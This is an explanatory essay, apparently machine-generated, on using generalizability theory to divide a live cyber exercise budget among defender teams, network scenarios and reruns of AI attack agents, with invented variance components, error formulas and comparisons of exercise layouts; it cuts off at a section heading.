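# Generalizability theory for dividing a live cyber exercise budget between defender teams, network scenarios and AI agent reruns

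## Live cyber trials and the basic ideas of generalizability theory

Generalizability theory is a branch of measurement statistics used to estimate how much of the variation in a set of scores comes from each of the measurement conditions, and then to work out how precise the measurements would be if they were arranged differently. Psychologists and educational researchers developed it for tests, where a candidate's score depends partly on which questions came up and who marked the answers.

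In a live cyber trial, an AI agent (an AI model together with the tools and software scaffold through which it acts) attacks a test network while a team of people defends it. The result depends on the agent, the team, the network and chance, since the same agent may act differently on a second attempt. Every further attempt takes money and working time, so organisers with a fixed budget must decide whether to bring in more defender teams, build more networks or have the agent repeat the same attack more often. Generalizability theory offers a quantitative way to decide, provided that someone has first measured how much each source contributes to the variation in results.

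### One match from start to finish

A match is one live attempt by one agent on one scenario while one defender team guards it. The scenario consists of a network, its starting conditions and the objective of the attack. Most such networks run on a cyber range, a closed installation of virtual machines, and the organisers can reset them by restoring a saved snapshot. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI’s hardened cyber range* (2026) describes a test by the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) in which the agent began on a machine running Kali Linux, an operating system stocked with attack tools. The agent could reach the network but had no login for it. It had to take control of the Windows systems in a fictional company's research division, which required recovering the stored, scrambled form of the administrator's password.

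That network had no defenders. *A Cyber Range Evaluation of Inductive Autonomous Network Incident Response Agents* (Nyberg, Sommestad and colleagues, 2026) describes the defenders' side more fully. In its experiment, a network of 37 virtual machines was under attack for two hours, about as long as the attacker needed to reach its goals when nobody resisted. The attacker was Lore, a purpose-built automation tool rather than a general AI model, so the experiment closely resembles the trials discussed here but is not one of them. Monitoring software collected events from the machines and raised an alert whenever an event matched one of its rules. Simulated employees were working on the same machines, and some alerts were false alarms. A defender who suspected an intrusion could either switch off a machine or cut the traffic between it and other parts of the network.

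Both moves hurt the network's owner as well as the attacker, because neither can use a machine that is off. Nyberg and colleagues therefore scored each defence by a joint cost, the damage from the intrusion plus the disruption from the response. One of their defending programs reacted to every alert it received, which blocked Lore effectively but caused heavy disruption to service. Five people experienced in reading logs did the same task and achieved the lowest joint cost.

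A trial of an attacking agent can score the agent simply, by whether it reached the objective before time ran out, or more finely, by how many steps of the attack it completed. Organisers who also want to rank the defenders need another scoring rule. At a Standoff exercise in October 2026, run by the Russian security company Positive Technologies, defender teams spent eight hours investigating attacks by people and by AI agents, and had to tell the two apart. Antipov (2026) reported in *ИИ вышел на киберполигон. На Standoff у хакеров появились цифровые напарники* that the organisers gave points for a technically correct investigation and also weighed the possible harm to the business. They put more value on complete evidence after a leak of personal data, and on speed after a disruption of equipment.

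A team of five would spend forty working hours on one eight-hour match, not counting the staff who run the network and check the scores. Large exercises take far more. NATO's Cyber Coalition 2026, in which the attackers were human, involved some 1,800 people over seven days. According to The Irish Times' *‘There is real pressure’* (2026), more than 90 of them sat together in a Dublin barracks, including lawyers and 18 people from the electricity company ESB. An undefended run is cheap by comparison. Help Net Security gives a median of $168 and 15.4 hours for one of the models that AISI tested. A human team guarding the network for that long would have to work in shifts.

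Human defenders pose a second difficulty because they remember the last attack even after a snapshot restores the machines. A rerun is a further match with the same agent, team and scenario that differs only in chance. Reruns are therefore easy to arrange on a range without defenders, but can only be approximated on a defended one.

### Why a success rate is not enough

In April 2026 AISI reported on an attack by Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview on a simulated corporate network named The Last Ones. Infosecurity Magazine's *AI Security Institute Advocates Security Best Practices After Mythos Test* recounted that the model completed the attack in three of ten attempts. All ten were reruns on one network without active defenders, so they help estimate how often the model would succeed if it tried that same network again. Ten attempts give an imprecise estimate, with a conventional 95% confidence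 interval of about 7% to 65%. They provide no direct evidence about how often the model would succeed on a different network, or on the same network with a team defending it.

Suppose, as an invented example, that the organisers bring in ten defender teams, and an agent plays one match against each on the same network and beats three. The agent may have a three-in-ten chance against any team. A second match against a team already in the building would then be as informative as a match against a new team, and probably cheaper. Or three of the teams may be weak enough to lose every time, while the other seven would win every time. In that case a second match would only repeat the first result, and the organisers would need new teams to improve the estimate. They should therefore spend their next money differently in the two cases, but they cannot tell from these ten results which case they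 are in, because no team played twice.

The same doubt applies to networks, and another doubt comes from combinations, such as that of an agent and a team. An agent may do unusually well against one team because, for example, that team tends to ignore the kind of alert the agent's methods set off. Statisticians call this an interaction, which is an effect of the combination beyond what the agent and the team each contribute separately.

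In Cyber Coalition, for example, Ireland entered two teams. One lost control for perhaps 10 or 15 minutes, a member of the Irish forces told The Irish Times, and the other held out the whole time. The steadier team may have been better, faced an easier moment in the attack, or been lucky. Comparing countries would be harder still, because each country adapted the common storyline to its own infrastructure, so nobody could tell whether a difference in results came from the team or the network.

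### From one error term to several

The older approach to such problems is classical test theory, which treats an observed score as the sum of a true score and one random error. In a cyber trial, the true score would be the agent's real level of performance, and the error would include everything else, such as a weak team, an easy network or a lucky rerun. An organiser using this approach can find out that a result is imprecise and that more matches will help. But because the single error term combines all these sources, the organiser can't tell whether to add teams, networks or reruns.

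Classical theory also makes the strong assumption that repeated tests are parallel, which requires them to be equally hard on average. Two exercises with five teams each would rarely meet that condition, since one group of teams may be stronger than the other. Generalizability theory requires only that both groups be drawn at random from the same pool, a relation that Brennan's 1992 teaching module, *Generalizability Theory*, calls "randomly parallel". The difference in difficulty between the two exercises then counts as a source of error, and its size can be estimated.

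Generalizability theory takes its statistical tools from analysis of variance, which divides the variation in data among its sources. Ronald Fisher and others worked on these methods between 1920 and 1955, and Lee Cronbach, Goldine Gleser and Nageswari Rajaratnam then applied them to measurement. Brennan (2003), in *Coefficients and Indices in Generalizability Theory*, traces the essentials of the theory to technical reports of 1960 and 1961, which the three revised into journal articles. One of these, by Cronbach, Rajaratnam and Gleser, appeared in 1963. In 1972 the three published the defining book, *The Dependability of Behavioral Measurements*, with Harinder Nanda. Brennan's 2001 book gives an extended treatment.

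Brennan warns against seeing generalizability theory as merely analysis of variance under another name. Analysis of variance is often used to test whether a difference exists, but generalizability theory is not concerned with such tests. This suits an exercise organiser, who already knows that defender teams differ and needs to know how much they differ, compared with networks and reruns, to divide the budget.

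### The basic terms

The object of measurement is whatever the score is meant to describe, such as the candidate in an examination or the agent in a cyber trial. By convention, it is called a person in most of the literature, but Brennan states that objects of measurement need not be people.

A facet is a set of similar measurement conditions that the organisers would have accepted in place of one another. Defender teams are one facet of a cyber trial, because the match used one bank's team but could have used another bank's. Scenarios are another facet. Each combination of agent, team and scenario is a cell, which holds several matches if the organisers order reruns.

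The universe of generalization is the set of teams and scenarios to which the organisers want their result to apply. The organisers must choose it, and can make it narrow or wide. In Brennan's running example, an investigator measures writing ability and accepts as markers only college instructors with a doctorate in English. An investigator interested in high-school teachers as markers would have little use for those findings. Similarly, if a trial concerns professional security teams guarding mid-sized corporate networks, paying for more of those matches would not make its result carry over to student volunteers or power stations.

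The agent's universe score is the average score it would earn over every team and every scenario in that universe. No one can observe it, because no one can hold all those matches. If an agent succeeds in 30% of the matches in an exercise but would succeed in 20% across the whole universe, the exercise has overstated its universe score by ten percentage points. The organisers see only the 30%, but they can estimate how large such gaps tend to be for an exercise of a given design.

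A generalizability analysis has two stages. A generalizability study, or G-study, collects scores under varied conditions and uses them to estimate variance components, the amounts of variation due to each source and each interaction. A pilot G-study could have three agents each face the same four teams on the same two networks, with two matches for every combination of agent, team and network. A decision study, or D-study, uses the estimated components to project the precision of future exercises. For example, it can estimate whether eight teams on two networks would give a more precise result than four teams on four networks. This calculation needs no further matches, but it is only as good as the estimates from the pilot.

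Brennan's example, also hypothetical, covers both stages. The investigator collects essays on several set topics and has several markers read each essay. The G-study shows that topics differ in difficulty much more than markers differ in strictness, with a variance component three times as large, and that the ranking of candidates changes much more from topic to topic than from marker to marker. In the D-study, the projected error therefore falls faster with each added topic than with each added marker, and adding markers beyond three hardly reduces it. An examination board with money to spare should set more essays. A cyber organiser can reason in the same way, with networks in place of topics and defender teams in place of markers, although the variance components for teams may well be larger than those for networks.

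### From examinations to cyber ranges

Applying this method to AI attackers means borrowing it from educational and performance testing. The closest model is probably the clinical examination for medical students. *An Overview of Generalizability Theory*, a set of teaching slides from the US National Council on Measurement in Education (NCME), includes one in which every student completed five timed stations and the same two experts rated each performance. An agent that works through several networks resembles a student who works through several stations. Defender teams are less like examiners. An examiner watches and gives a mark, whereas a defender team changes what the agent can do, so differences between teams could easily affect results more than differences between examiners do. The sizes of these effects in clinical examinations are therefore no guide to their sizes in a cyber exercise.

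So far, official AI cyber ranges cannot supply them either, because most of those reported in 2026 had no human defenders. The ranges "currently lack" active defenders, defensive tooling and penalties for setting off alerts, according to AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*. The harder range with the scrambled administrator password followed later in the year. According to AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026), two OpenAI models solved it in every completed run. Its machines had automated protection, but neither people nor AI systems responded to the intrusion.

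*Dynamic Cyber Ranges* (2026) ran each of its scenarios first without a defender and then with one, but the defender was itself an AI agent. *NATO's Crossed Swords Exercise Brings AI Agents Into Cyber Operations Training* (Kovacs, 2026) reports that NATO's cyber defence centre in Tallinn brought AI agents into its training for offensive operations in November. Standoff had human teams work on attacks by AI agents. Its published results name the leading teams but include no repeated matches under the same conditions, which an analyst would need to separate a team's skill from its luck. The undefended ranges offer direct evidence on reruns and some on networks, but organisers have to estimate the differences between defender teams from exercises with human attackers or pay for a pilot of their own.

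## The variance model for agents, teams, scenarios and reruns

To separate the effects of a weak defender team, an easy network and a lucky attempt on the match score, an analyst needs a model with a term for each. Generalizability theory models the score as an overall average plus an adjustment for each source of variation and each combination of sources. Gleser, Cronbach and Rajaratnam (1965), in *Generalizability of Scores Influenced by Multiple Sources of Variance*, wrote out this sum for measurements with two facets. A cyber trial with teams and scenarios has the same form, with the agent replacing the person being measured.

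### The parts of a match score

With capital letters for the adjustments, the score in one match is

Score = M + A + D + S + AD + AS + DS + ADS + R

M, the grand mean, is the average score over all the agents, teams and scenarios that the organisers have in mind. A is the agent's own effect, D is the defender team's and S is the scenario's. The terms with two or three letters are interactions, and R is rerun noise, the part of the score due to chance.

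Suppose the score is the share of the attack's steps that the agent completes, and the grand mean is .40. In one match the agent scores .70, which breaks down as follows.

| Term | What lies behind it in this match | Adjustment |
|---|---|---|
| A | The agent is better than most and would average .50 over all teams and scenarios | +.10 |
| D | The team is stronger than most, and agents average .30 against it | −.10 |
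| S | The network is easy because its administrators reuse passwords, and agents average .50 on it | +.10 |
| AD | The agent works through built-in administration tools, which this team seldom checks. It averages .46 against the team, where A and D alone would give .40 | +.06 |
| AS | The agent is clumsy with the web application at the edge of this network. It averages .55 here, where A and S alone would give .60 | −.05 |
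| DS | The team looks after similar networks in its daily work. Agents average .35 when they meet it here, where D and S alone would give .40 | −.05 |
| ADS | The agent's usual route through this network crosses a machine that this team does not watch. The cell averages .50, where all the terms above would give .46 | +.04 |
| R | The agent happened to try the right login early | +.20 |

The team in the example is strong in general and still does slightly worse against this agent than its general strength would suggest.

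Gleser and colleagues call their version of the equation a tautology, because the last term is defined as whatever the other terms leave over. Nobody can observe the averages in the table, since that would take an unlimited number of matches. The model becomes useful once an analyst estimates how large each kind of adjustment tends to be.

### From adjustments to variance components

Each kind of adjustment averages zero over the whole pool, so its variance, which measures its typical size, is the average of its square. The variance component for teams is the variance of the long-run averages the teams would have if each could face every agent on every scenario an unlimited number of times. Lower-case letters stand for the variances, so d is the variance of D, ad is the variance of AD, and so on. The table below gives invented components for a trial scored from 0 to 1.

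| Source | Symbol | Variance (invented) | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent | a | .010 | .10 |
| Defender team | d | .012 | .11 |
| Scenario | s | .018 | .13 |
| Agent by team | ad | .004 | .06 |
| Agent by scenario | as | .010 | .10 |
| Team by scenario | ds | .006 | .08 |
| Agent by team by scenario | ads | .004 | .06 |
| Rerun noise | r | .036 | .19 |
| Total for one match | | .100 | .32 |

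With these values, differences between agents account for only a tenth of the variance in single-match scores, and rerun noise accounts for more than a third, so one match would be weak evidence about an agent.

The sizes of the variance components also depend on the scoring rule. If the organisers recorded only success or failure, and half of all attacks succeeded, the total variance would be .25 instead of .100 and every component might change. Lee and Harris (2025), in *Reliability in Educational Measurement*, similarly warn against comparing standard errors directly across scoring procedures, because standard errors are in the units of the reported score.

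The components add up to the total because the adjustments are uncorrelated. Brennan points out that most of this lack of correlation follows from how the theory defines the effects and from random sampling, so it is less of an extra assumption than it looks. The model doesn't require scores to follow a normal distribution or the effects to be fully independent. Rerun noise, for example, can be small in a cell where the agent nearly always wins and large in an evenly matched one, and r is the average over all cells.

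Gleser and colleagues also assume that the order of the measurements makes no difference. This assumption suits live exercises less well, because defenders learn during the day. The model has no term for learning, so an improvement between the first match and the last would inflate some other variance component. If every team met the networks in the same order, the last network would look harder than it is.

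Shavelson (1991), in *Generalizability Theory and Military Performance Measurements*, uses hypothetical data to show why a facet's own effect and its interaction with the object of measurement need separate terms. Five soldiers load a revolver, clear a stoppage and unload it while four observers time them. The three tasks take very different times, with a variance component of 20.00, against 14.10 for the soldiers. But the soldier-by-task component is zero, because soldiers who are quick at one task are quick at the others. The observers' average times are similar, with a component of 2.45, but they disagree about which soldiers are faster, so the soldier-by-observer component is 8.75. In a cyber exercise, a network that is equally hard for every agent is like the revolver tasks, while a defender team that slows one agent much more than another is like the observers.

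Real data can contain large interactions too. Shavelson and Webb (1981), in *Generalizability Theory: 1973–1980*, describe a study by Gleser, Green and Winget of 20 disaster survivors. Two interviewers questioned each survivor, and two raters scored the interviews for anxiety. The variance component for survivors was 1.84, and the survivor-by-interviewer component was almost as large, at 1.82. The survivor-by-rater component was only 0.27. An interviewer can influence what a survivor discloses, whereas a rater only scores the interview. Defender teams are closer to the interviewers in this respect. We can't take a value for the agent-by-team component from this study, but it is a good reason not to assume that the component is negligible.

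### Absolute error

An exercise produces an average over several matches, and the organisers use it as if it were the agent's universe score, which is M + A. The gap between the two is the absolute error. In a crossed exercise, the agent faces each of n_d teams on each of n_s scenarios and plays n_r matches in every cell. When the organisers average the scores, they also average each kind of adjustment. M and A are the same in every match and cancel when one subtracts the universe score, which leaves

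Absolute error = average D + average S + average AD + average AS + average DS + average ADS + average R

The average of n unrelated draws from one pool has the variance of a single draw divided by n. The remaining work is to count the draws. An exercise with n_d teams contains n_d values of D, and also n_d values of AD, because the agent has one such effect for each team. In the same way it contains n_s values of S and of AS. There are n_d × n_s pairings of a team with a scenario, each with its own DS and ADS. Every match has its own R, so that term has n_d × n_s × n_r draws. Since the terms are uncorrelated, their variances add:

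Absolute error variance = (d + ad)/n_d + (s + as)/n_s + (ds + ads)/(n_d n_s) + r/(n_d n_s n_r)

The square root is the absolute standard error, in the same units as the score. The number of reruns appears only in the last term, so a thousand reruns in every cell would remove almost all the rerun noise but leave the first three terms unchanged.

An exercise with four teams, two scenarios and two matches in each cell has 16 matches. With the invented components, teams contribute .016/4 = .0040 to the error variance, scenarios .028/2 = .0140, pairings of team and scenario .010/8 = .00125, and reruns .036/16 = .00225. The total is .0215, so the standard error is about .15. Nearly two-thirds of the error variance comes from having only two scenarios. An analyst who ignored this structure and used the textbook formula for 16 unrelated observations would typically get a standard error of about .07,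 less than half the correct figure.

If only one agent takes part, the organisers can't tell a team that is strong against attackers in general from a team that happens to be strong against this agent. D merges with AD, S with AS, and DS with ADS. The agent component disappears because there is no second agent to compare it with. The invented table then shrinks to four lines.

| Source, with one agent | Sum | Variance (invented) |
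|---|---|---|
| Team | d + ad | .016 |
| Scenario | s + as | .028 |
| Team by scenario | ds + ads | .010 |
| Rerun | r | .036 |

This merging doesn't affect a projection of absolute error, since the formula adds the same pairs anyway. But the projection is based on an average over agents, and one agent may be far more sensitive to the choice of team than another. An agent that completes 95% of the steps everywhere can hardly vary at all. Lee and Harris similarly distinguish an overall standard error, which covers a whole group, from a conditional one, which applies at a particular level of true score. A pilot for planning the trial of a strong agent should therefore use that agent or one of similar strength.

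### Relative error

Absolute error matters when a decision depends on the level of a score. Shavelson's example is the written driving test, where the number of wrong answers decides a candidate's result, however well the others did. Absolute error also matters to a government deciding whether an agent is too capable to release without restrictions. A company choosing between two agents to test its own defences only needs to know which is better, so it doesn't matter if both scores are too high by the same amount.

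Relative error is the error in an agent's standing. To find it, take the observed difference between the agent's average and the average of all the agents in the exercise, and subtract the true difference, which is A. If all the agents face the same teams on the same scenarios, a weak team raises every agent's score equally, apart from interactions. So does an easy network, and so does a team that is unfamiliar with a particular network. The effects D, S and DS therefore cancel when one compares agents:

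Relative error variance = ad/n_d + as/n_s + ads/(n_d n_s) + r/(n_d n_s n_r)

With the invented components and the same 16 matches per agent, this comes to .0010 + .0050 + .0005 + .00225 = .00875, which gives a standard error of about .09 instead of .15. The difference between two particular agents has twice that error variance, .0175, because both agents contribute error. Its standard error is about .13, so an observed lead of .10 would be poor evidence that the leading agent is better.

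The cancellation requires all agents to face the same teams on the same networks. If each agent had its own teams and networks, a weak team would help only the agent assigned to face it, and the relative error would be as large as the absolute error.

Organisers who want to rank the defender teams can use the same components with the roles exchanged. Shavelson and Webb report that Cardinet, Tourneur and Allal named this the principle of symmetry, which means that any part of the design can become the object of measurement. The variance between teams, d, is then what the organisers want to detect. With n_a agents, the relative error variance is ad/n_a + ds/n_s + ads/(n_a n_s) + r/(n_a n_s n_r). The agent-by-team component, ad, counts as error in both cases, because an agent that one team finds unusually hard distorts the rankings of both teams and agents.

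### Two coefficients and an exercise with one agent

Measurement specialists often summarise precision as a single number between 0 and 1. One such number is the generalizability coefficient, which uses relative error and corresponds to the reliability coefficient of classical test theory. Another is the index of dependability, which uses absolute error.

Generalizability coefficient = a/(a + relative error variance)

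Dependability index = a/(a + absolute error variance)

For the 16-match exercise with invented components, the generalizability coefficient is .010/.01875 = .53 and the index of dependability is .010/.0315 = .32. The index is normally lower because absolute error includes all of relative error plus other sources of variance. In the study of disaster survivors, the generalizability coefficient was .33 with one interviewer and one rater, and .56 with two of each.

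Both formulas compare the error with the variance between agents, so the result depends on which agents took part. Suppose the organisers add some very weak and some very strong agents, which raises the variance between agents, a, from .010 to .040, and nothing else changes. The generalizability coefficient rises to .82 and the dependability index to .65, although the agents' scores are no more precise and the standard error is still .15. Lee and Harris likewise observe that the standard error is relatively insensitive to the characteristics of the group.

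An exercise with one agent provides no estimate of a. The organisers could borrow a value from another trial, but the coefficient would then depend heavily on how varied that trial's agents were. They should instead report the agent's average and its standard error, for example .40 with a standard error of .15. Brennan treats one standard error either side as a 68% interval, here .25 to .55, "with the usual caveats". Those caveats matter when two scenarios produce most of the uncertainty. Even with several agents, his later paper recommends almost always reporting the error variances alongside a coefficient.

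### Fixed and random facets

All the formulas so far treat teams and scenarios as random facets, meaning that the ones in the exercise represent a larger set. A facet is fixed if the organisers care only about the conditions they used. The choice depends on the claim they want to make, and the same matches can serve either purpose. Gleser and colleagues illustrate this with body weight. An investigator who studies changes from hour to hour would fix the occasion and generalise over weighing machines and observers. Another, who will use one machine for the whole project, could generalise over occasions and observers but not over machines.

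Suppose a company wants to know how an agent would fare on its two production networks, and the scenarios are faithful copies of them. No other network is of interest, so the scenarios are fixed. The universe score becomes the agent's average over all possible teams on those two networks. If they are easy, that is now a fact the score should reflect, and it no longer counts as error. The s and as components drop out of the absolute error:

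Absolute error variance, scenarios fixed = (d + ad)/n_d + (ds + ads)/(n_d n_s) + r/(n_d n_s n_r)

The team-by-scenario terms remain, because a different set of teams might have been better or worse prepared for these networks. In the invented 16-match exercise, the error variance falls from .0215 to .0075 and the standard error from .15 to .09.

For comparisons between agents, fixing the scenarios also moves the agent-by-scenario variance from error into universe-score variance. An agent's particular aptitude for these two networks becomes part of what the company wants to measure, so the universe-score variance rises from a to a + as/n_s, here from .010 to .015. The dependability index rises from .32 to .67. Brennan works through the same change in his writing test, which has three essay topics and two markers. Fixing the topics reduces the absolute error variance from .12 to .05 and raises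 the index from .68 to .86. In both cases the scores become more precise without more data because they now describe performance only on the fixed scenarios or topics.

Readers of a published result should therefore check which facets were treated as fixed. For example, the confidence interval for AISI's ten attempts on The Last Ones covers only rerun noise. Some cases fall between fixed and random. If only twelve national teams are eligible and eight take part, the error from the choice of teams is smaller than the formula for an unlimited pool would give, and it is zero when all twelve take part.

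Fixing a facet also raises the question of whether an average over its conditions is meaningful. Shavelson and Webb discuss a study by Erlich and Shavelson in which two raters observed teachers on three occasions during reading and mathematics lessons. The analysis averaged over the two subjects, although teachers behave quite differently in them. A school principal interested in general teaching style might accept that average, while a researcher might find that it distorts the behaviour under study. Shavelson and Webb suggest publishing results for each condition separately as well as for all of them together. This would also be good practice for a cyber exercise, because an agent that scores .75 on an office network and .05 on an industrial control network averages .40, a figure that neither network's owner can use.

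### The random-sampling objection

Treating a facet as random normally means that its conditions are a random sample from a defined set. Exercise organisers almost never sample this way, because they take the teams that volunteer and their engineers build the networks by hand.

The psychologist Jane Loevinger objected to the same practice in testing in 1965, in a passage that Shavelson and Webb quote. She complained that the choice of test items is "almost invariably expert selection rather than random sampling". Her more basic objection was that random sampling requires a population whose members can in principle be listed or indexed, and nobody has such a list of all possible test items. According to Shavelson and Webb, she even argued that every facet must count as fixed.

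Under Loevinger's argument, both teams and scenarios in a cyber trial would be fixed, so only rerun noise would count as error. The standard error of the invented 16-match exercise would fall to about .05, a third of the earlier figure, but the result would apply only to those four teams on those two networks. Few sponsors pay for an exercise to learn only that, and many readers would take the small standard error as applying to networks in general. An analyst who accepts Loevinger's argument has to state this limit as prominently as the standard error.

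Cronbach and his colleagues had a partial answer. In 1965, Gleser and colleagues argued that random sampling is a much weaker assumption than the equal variances and correlations that earlier methods required. This is a fair criticism of those methods, but it doesn't show that anyone has sampled at random. The 1972 book by Cronbach and colleagues, in a passage that Shavelson and Webb reproduce, defines the universe as the set of observations that would each have given the decision-maker a usable basis for the decision. On this view, the organisers need a rule for which teams and networks they would accept, but not a complete list of them. Brennan concedes that the sampling assumption is rarely, if ever, literally true, but defends it as a "useful idealization".

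Shavelson and Webb offer a better reply, based on Bruno de Finetti's idea of exchangeability. A set of results is exchangeable if shuffling the labels leaves the probability of every pattern unchanged. With ten defender teams, the pattern in which teams 1, 4 and 7 lose must be as probable as the one in which teams 2, 3 and 9 lose. An observer who expects the teams to differ but has no information about which are better would judge the results this way. Shavelson and Webb propose that a facet may count as random if the conditions in the study are exchangeable with conditions outside it, whether or not anyone sampled them. They suggest that many facets meet this standard.

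Exchangeability resolves Loevinger's second complaint, since it requires no catalogue. It resolves the first only where organisers can infer nothing about the likely results from how the sample was selected. They often can with volunteer teams, because a team that signs up to face an AI attacker probably has more spare staff, more confidence or more interest in the subject than a typical team. Volunteers may be exchangeable with other volunteers, but not with professional teams in general.

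The error formula can't correct for this. Suppose agents score .10 lower on average against volunteers than against professional teams. The exercise will then tend to understate an agent's universe score by .10, whether it uses four volunteer teams or forty. Adding teams will shrink the standard error, so the organisers will become more confident in a figure that is too low. Lee and Harris class such systematic influences as threats to validity and note that analysts rarely consider them when estimating reliability.

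The selection of hand-built networks can distort the variance component as well as the average. If engineers reuse the same templates and planted weaknesses, their networks will resemble each other more than real ones do. The estimate of s and the standard error will then be too small for the universe of real corporate networks. If engineers deliberately cover the whole range from trivial to nearly impossible, the estimate of s will be too large. If they build the second network to be harder than the first, as AISI did with its later range, anyone who knows this can't treat the two as interchangeable.

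The organisers can do several things about it, most of which cost little. They can define the universe as the pool they actually drew on, such as teams that would accept such an invitation and networks that this group of engineers would build. They can invite more teams than they need, or specify more networks than they intend to build, and choose among them at random. If they know that groups differ in an important way, as student and professional teams might, they can report the groups separately and treat teams as random only within each group. To extend the result to all professional teams, the organisers must then argue from other evidence about how volunteers differ from the rest.

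## Exercise layouts and which sources of variance they can separate

Exercise organisers must decide which teams will defend which networks, and how many times. This layout determines which variance components an analyst can estimate. If the layout mixes two components, no later calculation can separate them.

In each of the four layouts below, one agent plays 16 matches in total against four defender teams. With one agent, there are four sources of variance to separate: the team, the scenario, the team-by-scenario interaction and rerun noise.

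### Every team on every scenario

A crossed layout puts every team on every scenario. With two scenarios, 16 matches allow two in each cell.

| | Scenario 1 | Scenario 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Team 1 | 2 matches | 2 matches |
| Team 2 | 2 matches | 2 matches |
| Team 3 | 2 matches | 2 matches |
| Team 4 | 2 matches | 2 matches |

An analyst can estimate rerun noise from the differences between the two matches in each cell, then estimate variation between teams from the teams' averages and variation between networks from the scenarios' averages. Any remaining variation between cells, beyond what rerun noise would produce, comes from the interaction between teams and scenarios. This layout separates all four sources, and with several agents it would separate all eight components of the full model. Brennan favours a fully crossed G-study because separating all the components lets the analyst make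 projections for the widest range of later designs.

The drawback is that the exercise covers only two networks. For the same 16 matches, the organisers could have four.

| | Scenario 1 | Scenario 2 | Scenario 3 | Scenario 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Team 1 | 1 match | 1 match | 1 match | 1 match |
| Team 2 | 1 match | 1 match | 1 match | 1 match |
| Team 3 | 1 match | 1 match | 1 match | 1 match |
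| Team 4 | 1 match | 1 match | 1 match | 1 match |

If the agent does much better against Team 3 on Scenario 2 than the averages for that team and that network predict, the team may be badly prepared for the network, or the agent may have been lucky. Nobody can tell which without a second match in the same cell. Stanford AIMS Lab's *Reliability*, a textbook chapter on measuring AI systems, describes the same problem in benchmarks, where one graded answer isn't enough to tell a model's particular aptitude for a question from a lucky guess. In the chapter's simulation, an analysis of single answers badly overstated the interaction between model and question, and the estimate approached the true value only with repeated trials.

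In the invented example used so far, the team-by-scenario variance for one agent is .010 and rerun noise is .036. With one match per cell, an analyst can estimate only their sum, .046. A team-by-scenario variance of .040 and rerun noise of .006 would give the same sum. A second match in every cell would reduce this part of the error variance by 39% in the first case but only 7% in the second. The organisers therefore can't tell from these 16 matches whether reruns would be worth buying.

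An exercise with one match per cell can't separate the team-by-network interaction from rerun noise. Planners can still use its data to compare adding teams with adding networks if the future exercise also has one match per cell. The error formula then divides both variances by the same number, so planners need only their sum.

Rerunning a few cells chosen at random would use less of the budget than rerunning them all. Four extra matches would give a rough estimate of rerun noise, which the analyst could subtract from the sum. Reruns on an undefended copy of the network can't replace these matches, because they capture the agent's randomness but not the chance element in what the defenders notice and how they respond.

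### Different scenarios for each team

In a nested layout, each team faces scenarios that no other team faces. Eight networks, lettered A to H, can fill the 16 matches.

| | First network | Second network |
|---|---|---|
| Team 1 | A, 2 matches | B, 2 matches |
| Team 2 | C, 2 matches | D, 2 matches |
| Team 3 | E, 2 matches | F, 2 matches |
| Team 4 | G, 2 matches | H, 2 matches |

Only Team 1 defends network A. If the agent scores higher on A than on B, A may be an easier network in general, or Team 1 may be worse at defending it. This layout can't separate the scenario component from the team-by-scenario interaction, and Brennan calls such components "completely confounded".

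An analyst can add separate variance components to project a nested design, but can't split a nested design's combined variance back into those components. In Brennan's writing test, the person-by-marker variance is .04 and the residual is .12. If each topic has its own markers, the two combine into .16, and an analyst who had run only the nested study couldn't divide that figure.

Nesting is more attractive for the main exercise than for the pilot. With three topics and two markers per topic, Brennan's crossed design uses the same two markers throughout, while the nested design uses a different pair for each topic, six in total. Nesting reduces the absolute error variance from .12 to .10 because the result depends less on any one marker. Organisers could run a crossed pilot to estimate the variance components, then give each team different networks in the main exercise if they can afford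 to build them.

Large exercises often give each team its own network. Singapore's defence ministry, MINDEF (2023), reported that the teams in its Critical Infrastructure Defence Exercise defended "their respective digital infrastructure" against one combined attacking team. NATO's Cyber Coalition introduced separate national networks in 2026. Teams had previously defended an imaginary ally, according to The Irish Times. With one network per team, an analyst cannot distinguish the variance due to teams, scenarios and their interaction, but can separate rerun noise from that combined variance if the exercise includes reruns.

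Random assignment would at least make the fused component easy to interpret, but teams may choose scenarios that suit them. Ireland concentrated on its energy sector in 2026 because the electricity company ESB had sent more people than ever. If the Irish team then defended the power grid well, it might have been strong in general or only strong on electricity networks, because of its specialists.

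*Annual Critical Infrastructure Defence Exercise features AI cyberthreats for the first time* (Kong, 2026) reported that Singapore had tested its defenders against hundreds of AI agents. If each team again had its own infrastructure, using more agents would not help an analyst tell whether a team did well because it was strong or because its network was easy to defend.

### A rotated, partly crossed schedule

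The organisers can also have teams share some scenarios without running every team through all of them. In the schedule below, each team plays two of the four scenarios, and two teams play each scenario.

| | Scenario 1 | Scenario 2 | Scenario 3 | Scenario 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Team 1 | 2 matches | 2 matches | – | – |
| Team 2 | – | 2 matches | 2 matches | – |
| Team 3 | – | – | 2 matches | 2 matches |
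| Team 4 | 2 matches | – | – | 2 matches |

Teams 1 and 3 never defend the same network, but an analyst can compare them through Team 2, which shares one network with each. The analyst can also use these overlaps to test for interaction between team and scenario. For each team, the analyst subtracts the agent's average on one scenario from its average on the other, then adds the four differences: Team 1 (Scenario 1 minus 2), Team 2 (2 minus 3), Team 3 (3 minus 4) and Team 4 (4 minus 1). If each average were only a team effect plus a scenario effect, the effects would cancel and the total would be zero. A total further from zero than rerun noise can explain is evidence of interaction.

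That is the only test for interaction in this schedule, and one test gives a very poor estimate of a variance. The table below counts the independent comparisons available for each source. Four teams provide three comparisons, because the last team's distance from the average follows from the other three. Sixteen matches provide 15 in total, however the organisers arrange them.

| Layout | Team | Scenario | Team by scenario | Rerun | Components that fuse if several agents take part |
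|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Crossed, 2 scenarios, 2 matches per cell | 3 | 1 | 3 | 8 | None |
| Crossed, 4 scenarios, 1 match per cell | 3 | 3 | 9, fused with rerun | – | ads with r |
| Nested, 2 own scenarios per team, 2 matches per cell | 3 | 4, fused with team by scenario | – | 8 | s with ds, as with ads |
| Rotated, 4 scenarios, 2 matches per cell | 3 | 3 | 1 | 8 | None |

The crossed layout with reruns separates every source of variance, but it allows only one comparison between networks, so its estimate of the scenario component is too imprecise to be of much use. The rotated schedule estimates that component better but cannot separate out the interaction between team and network. It is the better choice for an organiser who expects networks to matter a great deal and particular pairings of team and network to matter little.

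### Why a live rerun is not a clean repeat

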